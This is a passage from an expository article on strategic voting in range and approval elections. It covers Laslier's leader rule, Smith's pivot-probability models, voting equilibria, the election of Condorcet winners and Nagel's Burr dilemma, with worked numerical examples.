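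The large probability p(A,B) doesn't appear in the weight of any other candidate, such as C. C's score matters only if C is in a near tie, so the voter should choose the score for that situation, however unlikely it is. To do that, the voter needs to know whom C would most likely be tied with. According to Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, it is the expected winner. If A is expected to win, C can tie with A for first place by catching up with A, but a tie between C and B for first place requires both of them to catch up with A.

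The resulting rule, which Laslier named in *The Leader Rule* (2009), needs no probabilities. The voter gives the top score to every candidate they like better than the expected winner and the bottom score to every candidate they like less. The expected winner gets the top score if the voter prefers them to the expected runner-up, and the bottom score otherwise. According to the eigenletter, a newsletter, Rob LeGrand independently found the same rule in 2002 and called it "Strategy A".

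A five-candidate example in Smith's 2005 paper illustrates the rule. Smith used it to study the Borda count, in which a voter ranks the candidates and gives them 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first to last. The table adds range voting scores for the same utilities and poll figures.

| Candidate | Poll | Utility | Sincere range score | Range score by the leader rule | Honest Borda points | Strategic Borda points |
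|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 4.6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 60 | 7.7 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 13 | 25 | 2.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 11 | 75 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A leads the poll, so the voter gives 10 to B and D, whom they like better than A, and 0 to C and E. A also gets 0 because the voter prefers B. The strategic Borda ballot ranks B above the voter's favorite and ranks E, whom the voter likes least, above both A and C. The strategic range ballot doesn't show how strongly the voter feels, but it never scores a candidate above one the voter likes more.

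The 2000 presidential election in Florida, which Laslier mentions, is a simpler case. George W. Bush's certified margin over Al Gore was 537 votes, and 97,421 people voted for Ralph Nader. Under plurality voting, a Nader supporter who preferred Gore to Bush had to choose between supporting Nader and helping to stop Bush. Under range voting, the same voter following the leader rule would have given Nader and Gore the top score and Bush the bottom score, whichever of the two front-runners was ahead.

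A popular version of the strategy, described by Frank and Peters (2026) in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, is to approve candidates from the favorite downward until the list includes one of the front-runners. If A is expected to win and B to come second, a voter who likes B best, C second and A third would approve only B. Under the leader rule, this voter would also approve C, because they prefer C to A. Stopping at B does no harm if the close race is between A and B, but if it is between A and C, the voter loses the chance to help C.

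When one candidate is almost certain to win, the expected-utility threshold gives the same scores as the leader rule. Suppose A, B and C have chances of 98, 1.9 and 0.1 percent, and a voter's utilities for them are 6, 10 and 7. The expected utility of the winner is 6.077, so the voter gives A a 0 and the other two a 10. B's small chance of winning is enough to raise the threshold above the voter's utility for A. If the voter had liked B and C less than A, the threshold would have been just below the utility for A, and only A would have received a 10.

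### Why one near tie outweighs the others

Laslier proved his result for approval voting, but it carries over to range voting as long as the best range ballot is extreme. To introduce uncertainty, he supposed that each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. As the electorate grows, the probability of an upset that needs more of these errors becomes negligible compared with that of one that needs fewer. A voter can then consider the possible races one at a time, starting with the most likely, without having to weigh the size of a possible gain against its probability.

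Smith's 2005 paper reaches a similar result from a model of polls. The voter learns each candidate's expected total from a poll, and the actual totals vary around these figures according to a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The central limit theorem predicts this shape for a sum of many independent ballots. If the electorate grows 100-fold, the gaps between the expected totals also grow 100-fold, but the typical random deviation grows only 10-fold. All upsets therefore become rarer, and the less likely ones become rarer much faster.

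To compare two kinds of near tie, Smith looks for the least surprising way each could happen, which he calls the "magic point". Suppose the poll gives A an average score of 5.4, B 5.0 and C 4.8. The least surprising tie between A and B has both at 5.2, and the least surprising tie between A and C has both at 5.1. In a large electorate almost all the probability of each tie lies close to its magic point, so the voter can compare the two ties by comparing the height of the bell curve at those points. If the averages have independent random errors with the same standard deviation σ, the chance of a tie between two candidates whose expected averages differ by d is roughly proportional to

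exp(−d² / 4σ²),

provided no third candidate would be ahead of them. Laslier derives the same expression in an appendix.

If voters' individual scores have a standard deviation of 3 and there are n other voters, then σ² = 9/n, and a tie between A and B is roughly e^(n/180) times as likely as a tie between A and C. The following figures also allow for the chance that the third candidate finishes ahead.

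| Other voters | Tie between A and B, compared with A and C | Tie between A and C, compared with B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 4 times as likely | 4 times as likely |
| 1,800 | 25,000 times as likely | 25 times as likely |
| 18,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ times as likely | 36,000 times as likely |

A voter has utilities of 10 for C, 6 for A and 5 for B. Giving A the top score gains the voter 1 if it makes A win instead of B, but loses 4 if it makes A win instead of C. With 180 other voters, the expected gain and loss almost cancel out. With 1,800, the vote is so much more likely to decide between A and B than between A and C that the expected gain is larger, and the voter does best to give A a 10, as under the leader rule.

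In Smith's model each candidate is also vastly more likely to win than the next one, which gives him a second proof that extreme ballots are best. The voter scores the candidates in order, starting with the most likely winner. When the voter reaches candidate X, the remaining candidates are too unlikely to win to affect the decision, so X's score can only determine whether X beats someone already scored. The voter therefore imagines the most likely situation in which X comes close to winning and works out the expected utility of the winner if X falls short. X gets the top score if X's utility is higher than that and the bottom score if it is lower. Unlike the expected-gain formula, this argument doesn't require three-way near ties to be negligible.

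That matters for candidates who are far behind. Add a candidate D with an average of 3.8 to the poll above. A tie between D and A alone would come at 4.6, but B and C are expected to finish above that, so they would also have to fall for the tie to be for first place. D is most likely to come close through a near tie of all four candidates at 4.75. Smith therefore compares D with a weighted average of the other three, while Laslier's rule compares D with A alone. Laslier's theorem depends on three-way near ties being negligible. He leaves the proof of that step to the reader, and the step is doubtful in cases like this one. Smith found that his own method can also lead to a misordered ballot.

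Laslier and Smith also disagree about the bell curve. Laslier warns that it is a poor approximation for events as rare as these. For example, it overstates the probability of 90 heads in 100 fair coin tosses by a factor of 74. Smith knew that the true probabilities fall off faster than the curve, but argued that this helps his method because it concentrates the probability of a tie even more tightly around the magic point. He is right about any one tie, but the voter has to compare the probabilities of two ties, and the curve may overstate one more than the other. For this reason, Laslier used the exact distribution of the errors instead.

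### How much a poll can settle

The enormous ratios in the table depend on voters deciding independently. Smith noted that the random variation would be much larger if people voted in blocs of, say, 1,000. An electorate of 180,000 voting in such blocs would behave like 180 independent voters, and the most likely race would be only four times as likely as the next.

Polls can also have errors that don't depend on the size of the electorate. Suppose each candidate's average in the poll above has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The relative pivot probabilities are then about 0.65 for A and B, 0.26 for A and C, and 0.09 for B and C. For the voter with utilities of 10 for C, 6 for A and 5 for B, the weight on A is 0.65 × 1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.39. This voter should give A the bottom score, contrary to the leader rule, because C is still a serious contender. The leader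 rule is safest when the polls are good and the third candidate is well behind. Otherwise, the voter has to calculate the weights.

Calculating the weights requires pivot probabilities that hardly anyone could state with confidence. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) lets voters hold a set of probabilities instead. The model covers only plurality voting, but one of its decision rules is easy to apply here. A cautious voter changes a vote only if the expected gain is not negative under any probability in the set and is positive under at least one. If the voter with utilities of 10, 6 and 0 for A, B and C still puts p(A,C) at 0.1 but can say only that p(A,B) is between 0.5 and 0.7, the weight on B could be anything from +0.4 to −1.6. Either raising B to 10 or lowering B to 0 might be a mistake, so a cautious voter leaves B at 6. A voter willing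 to use a best guess for the probabilities would still score B at 0 or 10.

Frank and Peters think that identifying the front-runners is too much to ask of voters, since it means predicting how others will vote strategically. They propose an instruction for approval voting that needs only a poll of first choices. Each voter approves candidates in order of preference, starting with the favorite, until the approved candidates are together the first choices of at least a fixed share of voters. Suppose the share is 38 percent and the poll shows 30 percent for A, 45 for B and 25 for C. A voter who likes A best and B second approves both, because A's 30 percent is below the required 38. Frank and Peters measure each voter's dissatisfaction as a distance from the winner. With a share of about 38.2 percent, the total distance is never more than about 4.24 times the smallest total for any candidate.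 This guarantee holds only if everyone follows the instruction, including voters who could do better with another ballot.

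## When a middle score or a misordered ballot is the better strategy

The argument for extreme ballots assumes that a ballot's chance of deciding a race grows in proportion to the score difference. This can be badly wrong when there are only a few voters. In Smith's example, scores run from 0 to 1, and a voter has utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for A, B and C. The voter knows that the other ballots add up to one of two sets of totals, but not which.

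| Voter's scores for A, B, C | Other totals are 1, 1.1, 1 | Other totals are 0, 1.1, 1.2 | Average utility if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | A wins | C wins | 5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | B wins | B wins | 5 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | A wins | B wins | 7.5 |

The ballot with the middle score elects the best available candidate in both cases, and no extreme ballot does. A has to gain 0.1 points on B in the first case, and B has to gain 0.1 points on C in the second, so any score for B between 0.1 and 0.9 works in both. The sincere score of 0.5 is in that range, but so is an insincere score of 0.2.

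The middle score wins because the points given to B aren't all equally useful; uncertainty alone wouldn't produce this result. All the benefit against C comes from the first tenth of the scale, and all the harm to A comes from the last tenth. In general, a middle score can win both races if the two deficits add up to less than the width of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a score of 5 works if the deficits are 4 and 4, but no score works if they are 5 and 5.

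Smith's second example replaces the two known possibilities with a random voter. There are three voters, again scoring from 0 to 1. The first gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0.798 and 0.618. The second gives each candidate a uniformly random score. The third has utilities of 1, 0.832 and 0 for A, B and C, gives A the top score and C the bottom score, and must choose a score for B. Smith estimated the expected utilities from 25 million simulated elections, but the chances of winning can be calculated exactly.

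| Score for B | A wins | B wins | C wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.4% | 27.9% | 11.7% | 0.8359 |
| 0.58 | 19.1% | 79.3% | 1.5% | 0.8512 |
| 0.83 (sincere) | 6.9% | 93.1% | 0% | 0.8436 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0% | 0.8354 |

Raising B's score to 0.58 removes most of the risk that C wins. Once B's score is above 0.82, C can't win at all, so further points for B only take victories away from A. Smith also tried an election with two random voters and somewhat different numbers. The best score there was about 0.46, but it beat the better extreme ballot by only 0.0043, compared with 0.0153 here.

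### A middle score among strategic voters

The other voters in these examples do not vote strategically, but a middle score can also be a voter's only best choice when everyone does. In one example, seven voters can give each candidate 0, 1 or 2 points, and a fair draw settles ties.

| Voters | Utilities for A, B, C | Scores for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 0, 6, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
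| 6 | 0, 1, 6 | 0, 0, 2 |
| 7 | 0, 3, 6 | 0, 0, 2 or 0, 1, 2 or 0, 2, 2, with equal chances |

If voter 4 gives C 1 point, A and C get 6 points each, and B gets 4, 5 or 6 depending on voter 7's ballot. Voter 7 values B exactly halfway between A and C, so all three of this voter's ballots have the same expected utility, and voter 4 doesn't know which one voter 7 will cast. A third of the time B joins A and C in a three-way tie, and voter 4's expected utility is about 1.11. If voter 4 gives C nothing, A wins unless B ties with A, and the expected utility is 1. If voter 4 gives C 2 points, C wins, and the expected utility is also 1.

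Voter 5 is in the same position, and nobody else can gain by changing ballots either, so this is an equilibrium. It is also trembling-hand perfect, meaning that the ballots still make sense when voters have a tiny chance of marking them wrongly. The equilibrium depends on voter 7 being exactly indifferent, but voter 4 could have the same reason to choose a middle score just from being unsure what voter 7 wants. The middle score remains best as long as the chance that voter 7 gives 2 points to B is between about 27 and 43 percent.

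The formula assumes that three-way ties are rare and that each point matters about as much as the next. Neither assumption holds in this election, but both become more reasonable as the electorate grows. Suppose scores on a scale from 0 to 10 are independent and have a standard deviation of 3. With six other voters, the difference between two candidates' totals has a standard deviation of about 10 points, the width of the scale. With 10,000 other voters it is about 424 points, and in a close race a lead of 9 is almost as likely as a lead of 1. In an electorate that large, a middle score can be best only if the reasons for raising and lowering B almost cancel out, and then the voter has little to gain from getting B's score exactly right.

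### Misordered ballots need a fourth candidate

With three candidates, a voter never needs a misordered ballot, however small the electorate. It is always safe to give the favorite the top score and the least liked candidate the bottom score, and the remaining candidate then can't be out of order. Laslier and Sanver (2010), in *The Basic Approval Voting Game*, prove a corresponding result for approval voting. With at least three voters, the only ballots worth considering approve every favorite and no least liked candidate, but the theorem doesn't restrict the candidates in between. With four candidates, the two in between can be in the wrong order.

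*Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style* gives a version of an example that Smith traces to Steven Brams. Two liberals, L1 and L2, are running against two conservatives, C1 and C2. One voter prefers L1 to L2, L2 to C1, and C1 to C2. All the other voters regard the two liberals as identical, and the two conservatives too. Rain will reduce turnout in either the liberal or the conservative part of the country, but nobody knows which, so the race will almost certainly be between the two liberals or between the two conservatives. The voter should give the top score to L1 and C1 and the bottom score to L2 and C2, which puts C1 above L2 even though the voter prefers L2.

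To see how strong the link within each pair has to be, give the voter utilities of 10, 8, 2 and 0. Suppose the relative pivot probabilities are 0.46 for the two liberals, 0.46 for the two conservatives, and 0.02 for each of the four races between a liberal and a conservative. The weight on L2 is

0.46 × (8 − 10) + 0.02 × (8 − 2) + 0.02 × (8 − 0) = −0.64,

and the weight on C1 is +0.64.

| Scores for L1, L2, C1, C2 | Expected gain |
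|---|---|
| 10, 0, 10, 0 | 19.2 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 12.8 |
| 10, 10, 10, 0 | 12.8 |
| 10, 8, 2, 0 (sincere) | 8.96 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 6.4 |

The best ballot still uses only extreme scores, as the formula predicts, but no single utility threshold separates the top scores from the bottom ones. Weber's condition for an ordered ballot fails here because L2's chances of being in a close race depend heavily on the opponent. The misordering disappears if each close race between a liberal and a conservative is more than one seventh as likely as each close race within a pair. The voter should then give both liberals a 10 and both conservatives a 0.

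Smith admits that newspaper polls don't publish the correlations a voter would need for this calculation, but he considers the situation reasonably plausible. He also gives an example without correlations, in which the poll totals for A, B, C and D are in the ratio 100:80:70:10 and the voter's utilities are 0, 20, 70 and 25. (Smith first had 70 in mind for C, but his proof only requires C's utility to be large enough.) The likeliest tie is between A and B, so B gets the top score and A the bottom score. C's likeliest tie is with A, so C also gets the top score. Like the trailing candidate in the earlier poll, D is most likely to come close to winning when all four candidates nearly tie, here at 65. If D then falls short and the other three are equally likely to win, the voter's expected utility is 30, which is more than D's 25. D therefore gets the bottom score, while B, whom the voter likes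 less, gets the top score.

The leader rule would give D the top score, but the disagreement hardly matters in practice because D is so unlikely to be in contention.

Smith estimated how often his reasoning leads to a misordered ballot by simulating voters with random, normally distributed utilities. Each voter considered the candidates in order from most to least likely to win, approving the better of the first two and then anyone better than the average of the candidates already considered. With four candidates, 2.9 percent of voters cast a misordered ballot. The share rose to 7.3 percent with five candidates, 12.1 percent with six and 29.9 percent with ten.

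These figures show how often a rule of thumb produces misordered ballots, not how often such a ballot is best. The rule gives equal weight to all the earlier candidates, even those with almost no chance of being in the same near tie. The leader rule would never misorder the same voters' ballots. The stakes also appear small. In Smith's simulations with four and five candidates, replacing ordinary threshold voting with his full strategy changed expected utility by about one part in 1,000.

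### When correct order returns

Misordering can also happen in an equilibrium. *Approval Voting*, a 2005 paper by Francesco De Sinopoli, Bhaskar Dutta and Jean-François Laslier, has an example with three voters and four candidates. The first voter has utilities of 1,000, 867, 866 and 0 for A, B, C and D. The second voter always approves B and also approves A with probability 3/4. The third always approves D and also approves C with probability 3/4. The first voter's only best ballot approves A and C but not B.

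The voter approves C rather than B because B is certain to have one approval already, and with a second, A could never do better than tie with B. C may have no approvals yet, so approving C leaves A a chance of winning outright. The equilibrium survives small changes in everyone's utilities, but the voter gains very little from the misordering. Approving A and C is worth 917.4, compared with 917.0 for approving A alone.

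The example depends on the voter having only two possible scores. Suppose the first voter could use a scale from 0 to 10, while the other two kept their extreme ballots. Scores of 10, 5, 0 and 0 would elect A whenever the second voter also supports A, and B otherwise. That ballot is worth 966.8, far more than any approval ballot, and its scores are in the right order. With so few voters, a middle score can work better than a misordered ballot.

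In a large electorate, middle scores lose this advantage, and whether misordering is ever worthwhile depends on what makes the result uncertain. With the independent recording errors that Laslier assumed, the best approval ballot is never misordered. He noted that the errors would be correlated if the uncertainty were about who turns out, since an extra voter who approves two candidates adds to both totals. In *Sincere Scoring Rules*, Nuñez (2010) found that when the number of voters is random, approval voting leads to ordered ballots with three candidates but not always with more. Nuñez (2014) traced one kind of misordering in such elections to correlation between candidates' scores, which also causes the misordering in the example of the liberals and conservatives.

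### Raising the wrong candidate

Voters are much more likely to go wrong by misjudging which candidates are close. Suppose 12 voters score A, B and C as 10, 6 and 0. A poll suggests that the sincere totals will be 590 for A, 600 for B and 620 for C, so the 12 voters raise B to 10 to stop C. But the true sincere totals are 640, 600 and 590, and the extra 48 points make B beat A, their favorite, by 648 to 640.

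| Score that all 12 voters give B | If the poll is right | If the poll is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | C wins, 620 to 600 | A wins, 640 to 600 |
| 8 | B wins, 624 to 620 | A wins, 640 to 624 |
| 10 | B wins, 648 to 620 | B wins, 648 to 640 |

The 12 voters give B the top score and defeat A by 8 points. A score of 8 would have been right in either case. A group that votes as a bloc is like a single voter with a much wider scale, so a middle score can be its best choice even when the electorate is too large for a single voter to benefit from giving one. A campaign telling thousands of supporters how to score a compromise candidate therefore can't rely only on the theorem about individual voters.

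The voters could also have failed because too many or too few of them voted strategically. Slinko and White (2013), in *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?*, study this risk for ranked ballots. They assume that a voter knows everyone's preferences but not how many like-minded voters will cast the same strategic ballot, and that all other voters are sincere. A strategic vote is safe if it can't give the voter a worse result than sincere voting would, however many like-minded voters join in. It is unsafe if the result could be worse because too many join in (overshooting) or too few do (undershooting). They prove that every non-dictatorial ranked-ballot rule that can elect any of three or more candidates sometimes gives a voter an incentive to cast a safe strategic vote.

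Their example of overshooting uses the Borda count with 94 voters and three candidates. The sincere totals are 96 for A, 99 for B and 87 for C, and 17 voters rank A first, B second and C third. These voters can take a point from B only by ranking B last, which gives the point to C. If between four and eight of them do this, A wins. If ten or more do it, C wins, which is the worst result for all 17.

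Suppose a range election has three candidates, and a group of like-minded voters sincerely give their favorite the maximum score and their least favorite the minimum. The only score they have any reason to change is the middle candidate's. However many of them change it, raising it can only make that candidate the new winner, and lowering it can only make the new winner whichever of the other two has more points. So if a change can help them, having too many or too few of them take part can't make it backfire.

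Undershooting is possible when sincere ballots don't use the full scale. In the earlier election with sincere totals of 612 for A, 611 for C and 608 for B, one voter who scored B at 8, A at 6 and C at 0 elected C by exaggerating. If a second voter with the same scores had also exaggerated, B would have won with 612. Such voters could avoid the risk by raising B's score and leaving A's unchanged. It would then take three of them to elect B, but fewer would do no harm. Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, an earlier version of their paper, observed that such accidents are more likely when the sincere result is close to a tie.

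Raising B to stop C is safe in Slinko and White's sense if C would otherwise win, as the 12 voters believed. Their definition assumes the sincere result is known, so it doesn't account for a bad poll. If A would otherwise win, raising B can only hurt these voters. Slinko and White regard voting for Gore in 2000 as safe for Nader's supporters, because those supporters could be confident that Nader would not win. Supporters of a candidate with a real chance can't be as confident that their candidate will lose.

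The opposite mistake is to lower a compromise candidate needed to stop someone worse. Suppose the sincere totals are 700 for A, 690 for B and 560 for C. Twenty voters score A at 10 and B at 8, another twenty do the reverse, and all forty score C at 0. If only one group lowers its second choice to 0, its favorite wins. If both do, A falls to 540 and B to 530, and C wins. Nagel (2006) describes approval voting as a game of Chicken when two leading candidates appeal to the same voters, because each side wants the other to give way. He argues that this tension, more than any miscalculation, produced the tie between Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr in 1800, under an early American system that resembled approval voting.

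In a large election, these dangers give a single voter reason to doubt which end of the scale is right for a compromise candidate. They favor a middle score only if the voter wants something other than the highest expected utility. One example is the voter with utilities of 10, 6 and 0, whose weight on B was −0.6 under one forecast and +2.4 under another. A score of 0 for B could be 24 worse than the best ballot, and a score of 10 could be 6 worse. A score of 8 is at most 4.8 worse, so it suits a voter who wants to minimize the largest possible regret.

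## What happens when every voter exaggerates

In a large election, a voter's best ballot depends on a forecast, which we have so far taken as given. But other voters read forecasts too, and if enough of them change their scores in response to a poll, the poll may no longer be right on election day.

With only two candidates, forecasts don't matter, because an extreme ballot is a voter's best choice whatever other voters do. When everyone exaggerates, range voting becomes majority rule. If all 999 voters in Darlington's simulation exaggerated, A would win with 551 top scores to B's 448. With three or more candidates, the result depends on which forecasts are still correct after voters react to them.

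### Forecasts that come true

Myerson and Weber call such a situation a voting equilibrium: voters act on a forecast, and their ballots produce a result that justifies it. Formally, an equilibrium consists of a choice of ballots for each type of voter and a pivot probability for each pair of candidates, with all voters sharing the same probabilities. Every ballot must have the largest possible expected gain for the voter who casts it, and the probabilities must fit the totals. If S(i) is candidate i's expected total and S(i) > S(j), then for every third candidate k,

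p(j,k) ≤ ε · p(i,k),

where ε is a small positive number. This is the ordering condition. It makes a near tie between k and the weaker candidate j much less likely than one between k and the stronger candidate i. The ballots form an equilibrium if, however small ε is, some set of positive pivot probabilities satisfies the condition and makes all of these ballots best.

When no two candidates have equal totals, the most likely near tie is therefore between the top two, and any other candidate is most likely to nearly tie with the leader. The leader rule is based on these assumptions, so strategic voters follow it in an equilibrium without tied totals.

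The pivot probabilities must be positive because otherwise almost any result would count as an equilibrium. Laslier points out that once a candidate is three votes ahead, no single voter can change the winner, so nobody has a reason to change ballots. Requiring each voter to cast a reasonable ballot still leaves many results possible. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, show that the possible outcomes of approval voting include those of many other rules, such as scoring rules and the single transferable vote.

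Myerson and Weber proved that at least one equilibrium always exists, but there may be several. In *Approval Voting*, Weber gives an example with two allied candidates, here called A1 and A2, and an opponent, B. Thirty percent of voters have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for A1, A2 and B, another 30 percent have 9, 10 and 0, and the remaining 40 percent have 0, 0 and 10. The table shows how these voters would respond to five forecasts under approval voting.

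| Forecast | Approve A1 | Approve A2 | Approve B | Does the forecast come true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 first, B second | 60% | 30% | 40% | Yes |
| A2 first, B second | 30% | 60% | 40% | Yes |
| A1 and A2 both ahead of B | 30% | 30% | 40% | No |
| B ahead of both A1 and A2 | 60% | 60% | 40% | No |
| All three level | 40% | 40% | 40% | Yes |

In the first two rows, the forecast alone determines which ally wins. If voters believe A2 cannot win, A2's supporters also approve A1 to stop B, while A1's supporters have no reason to approve A2. A2 then finishes last, as predicted. Weber notes that candidates can exploit this by trying to influence voters' beliefs about who is viable.

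The last row holds only if a near tie between A1 and A2 is nine times as likely as one between B and either ally. For a supporter of A1 or A2, the weight on the second choice is then proportional to 9 × (9 − 10) + 1 × (9 − 0) = 0, so the voter does equally well whether or not they approve that candidate. If a third of these voters approve both allies, all three candidates tie.

In this example, range voting has no equilibrium in which B is the only likely winner, but plurality voting does. In that equilibrium, the two allied candidates look equally far behind B, so their supporters have no reason to abandon their favorites, and B wins with 40 percent of the vote.

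### Why more grades bring no new winners

Weber's example uses approval voting, but in a large electorate range voting has equivalent equilibria, however many grades the scale has. Núñez and Laslier prove this in *Preference Intensity Representation*, starting from the fact that a ballot with middle scores is a weighted average of extreme ballots. For example, the ballot 10, 6, 0 is the average of the ballots 10, 10, 0 and 10, 0, 0, with weights of 60 and 40 percent.

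The expected-gain formula is linear in the scores, so the gain from the middle ballot is the same weighted average of the gains from the two extreme ones. If the middle ballot is among the voter's best, neither extreme ballot can be better. All three must then be equally good, because a worse extreme ballot would pull the average below the best.

Suppose 1,000 voters of the same type cast the ballot 10, 6, 0, giving the candidates 10,000, 6,000 and 0 points in total. If 600 of them switch to 10, 10, 0 and 400 to 10, 0, 0, the totals stay the same. The old pivot probabilities are still consistent with these totals, so everyone else's ballot is still best. Repeating the exchange for each type of voter leads to an equilibrium in which everyone casts an extreme ballot and the expected totals are unchanged.

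Dividing every score by 10 turns the extreme ballots into approval ballots without changing the order of the candidates or which ballots are best. Conversely, multiplying the ballots of an approval equilibrium by 10 gives a range voting equilibrium, because a ballot with intermediate scores is an average of extreme ballots and can't do better than the best of them.

Range ballots that don't reach both ends of the scale never occur in equilibrium. Scores of 8, 6 and 2, for instance, are a weighted average of ballots, with 20 percent of the weight on 10, 10, 10 and another 20 percent on 0, 0, 0. Both of those ballots amount to abstaining, so the voter could gain more by replacing them with a useful ballot.

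The level equilibrium in Weber's example can also be reached with middle scores. On a scale from 0 to 10, two thirds of the allies' supporters could give their second choice a 3 and the other third could give a 4. The average is 3⅓, so the candidates again finish level. Strategic voters may therefore use middle scores in equilibrium, but only when they are indifferent, and these scores don't let any candidate win who couldn't have won under approval voting.

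Dhillon and Mertens anticipated the result in 1999, in their work on relative utilitarianism. They remarked that, except perhaps in very small groups, voters would want to score every candidate at 0 or 1, which seemed to make the procedure approval voting. Núñez and Laslier proved the remark as a theorem and extended it to other rules. Strategic voters care about the extreme ballots a rule allows, not the number of grades in between. Under cumulative voting, for example, each voter divides a fixed number of points among the candidates. The extreme ballots give all the points to one candidate, so cumulative voting is equivalent to plurality voting when voters are strategic.

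Approval voting and range voting have the same possible equilibria, but the same voters can still elect different winners under each. In Weber's example, they might settle on A1 under approval voting and on A2 under range voting. The equivalence assumes that everyone is strategic and that a ballot's effect is proportional to its score differences. The second assumption can fail in a small electorate, but even there, according to *Overstating*, a paper on the same problem, a longer scale doesn't significantly change the set of possible winners.

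### When the majority's candidate wins

Laslier showed that when every voter follows the leader rule on the same correct forecast, the winner is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat every opponent in a two-way majority vote. Each voter approves only the front-runner they prefer of the two, so the leader gets approval from more than half of the voters and the runner-up from fewer than half. Every other candidate gets approval from the voters who prefer that candidate to the leader. These candidates finish behind the runner-up, so fewer than half of the voters prefer any one of them to the leader.

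The proof assumes a large electorate, no tied totals and no voter who is indifferent between two candidates. Any equilibrium then elects the Condorcet winner. If such a candidate exists and a single opponent does best against them, there is exactly one equilibrium without ties. The equivalence extends this result to range voting, so a rule meant to measure the strength of preferences ends up following majority preferences.

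The Condorcet winner may not be the candidate with the most utility. Suppose 55 percent of voters score A, B and C at 10, 8 and 0, and 45 percent score them at 1, 10 and 0. With 100 voters, the sincere totals are 595 for A, 890 for B and 0 for C. If everyone follows the leader rule, the first group lowers B from 8 to 0, the second lowers A from 1 to 0, and A wins by 550 to 450 because the totals no longer include the majority's high scores for B.

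Sometimes no candidate beats all the others. Suppose 45 percent of voters rank the candidates A, B, C, another 30 percent rank them B, C, A, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the poll puts A first and C second, 45 percent of voters approve A and 55 percent approve C under the leader rule. If a new poll then puts C ahead of A, 75 percent approve B. Voters' responses eventually overturn any forecast of a single winner, so any equilibrium must involve tied totals.

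The ordering condition is an assumption, and a model that derives pivot probabilities from uncertain turnout can violate it. *Voter coordination in elections* (Durand, Macé and Núñez, 2023) studies approval voting in such a model with three candidates. They prove that whenever there is a Condorcet winner, some equilibrium elects that candidate, but other equilibria can elect someone else. In some of these other equilibria, the likeliest close race is between the candidates with the highest and lowest totals. This can happen because candidates who share supporters gain and lose votes together, which makes a tie between them less likely.

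Equilibria that elect someone other than the Condorcet winner seem to be rare. Durand and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of preferences at random and looked for equilibria in which the strength of preferences plays no part. Only 0.1 percent of the electorates with a Condorcet winner had such an equilibrium that elected another candidate. The researchers also simulated campaigns that began with a random poll. After each new poll, some voters adjusted their ballots in response to a weighted average of the polls so far.

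| | Approval voting | Plurality voting |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner elected, when there was one | 99.96% | 66.1% |
| Campaign settled down, when there was a Condorcet winner | 99.97% | 100% |
| Campaign settled down, when there was none | 19.3% | 100% |

Plurality voting always stabilized because its forecasts are easily self-fulfilling. Voters concentrated on the two candidates whose race looked closest in the first poll, and the third never recovered. The excluded candidate was the Condorcet winner about a third of the time.

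Durand and colleagues also compared candidates' total utilities, with each voter's utility set to 1 for their favorite and 0 for their least liked candidate. They assumed that a Condorcet winner exists and that utilities for second choices are spread symmetrically around one half. Under these assumptions, the approval voting winner has above-average total utility in any equilibrium where one close race is clearly the most likely. Plurality voting can elect a candidate with only about half the average. The results describe random electorates rather than real ones, and they apply to range voting only to the extent that the expected-gain formula does.

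### Two allies and a common opponent

In Weber's example, either of two competing forecasts can come true because B's supporters are indifferent between the allies, an indifference that Laslier's theorem doesn't allow. The example is also the setting for the game of chicken mentioned earlier. Nagel treated this game as a serious problem for approval voting in *A Strategic Problem in Approval Voting* (2006), and in a 2007 article named it the Burr dilemma, after the American election of 1800.

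Suppose A1 and A2 are allies running against B. Of 100 voters, 31 score A1 at 10, A2 at 8 and B at 0. Another 29 score A1 at 8, A2 at 10 and B at 0, and the remaining 40 score B at 10 and both allies at 0. Each ally's supporters can leave their score for the other ally at 8 or lower it, to as little as 0.

| Who shades? | A1 | A2 | B | Utility to A1's supporters | Utility to A2's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
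| Nobody | **542** | 538 | 400 | 10 | 8 |
| Only A2's supporters | 310 | **538** | 400 | 8 | 10 |
| Only A1's supporters | **542** | 290 | 400 | 10 | 8 |
| Both groups | 310 | 290 | **400** | 0 | 0 |

In a game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Here, leaving the ally at 8 is like swerving. If A1's supporters do so, A2's supporters do better by shading. But if A1's supporters shade, A2's supporters do better to leave A1 at 8, because otherwise B wins. The stable outcomes are the two in which only one group shades. Nagel finds that they favor whichever ally has an early lead or, if the allies start level, the less cooperative one.

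A1 wins when nobody shades, but by only 4 points, and a single A2 supporter can reverse that by lowering A1 from 8 to 0. This gives A1's supporters a reason to shade first. If they do, and make sure everyone knows it, they can put A2 out of contention, leaving A2's supporters to choose between A1 and B.

If neither group gives way, the fight can escalate one voter at a time. Suppose supporters of A2 and A1 take turns lowering their score for the other ally to 0. After 17 voters on each side have done so, A1 has 406 points and A2 has 402. The next A2 supporter lowers A1's total to 398, which puts A2 in the lead. The next A1 supporter retaliates by lowering A2's total to 394, and B wins with 400.

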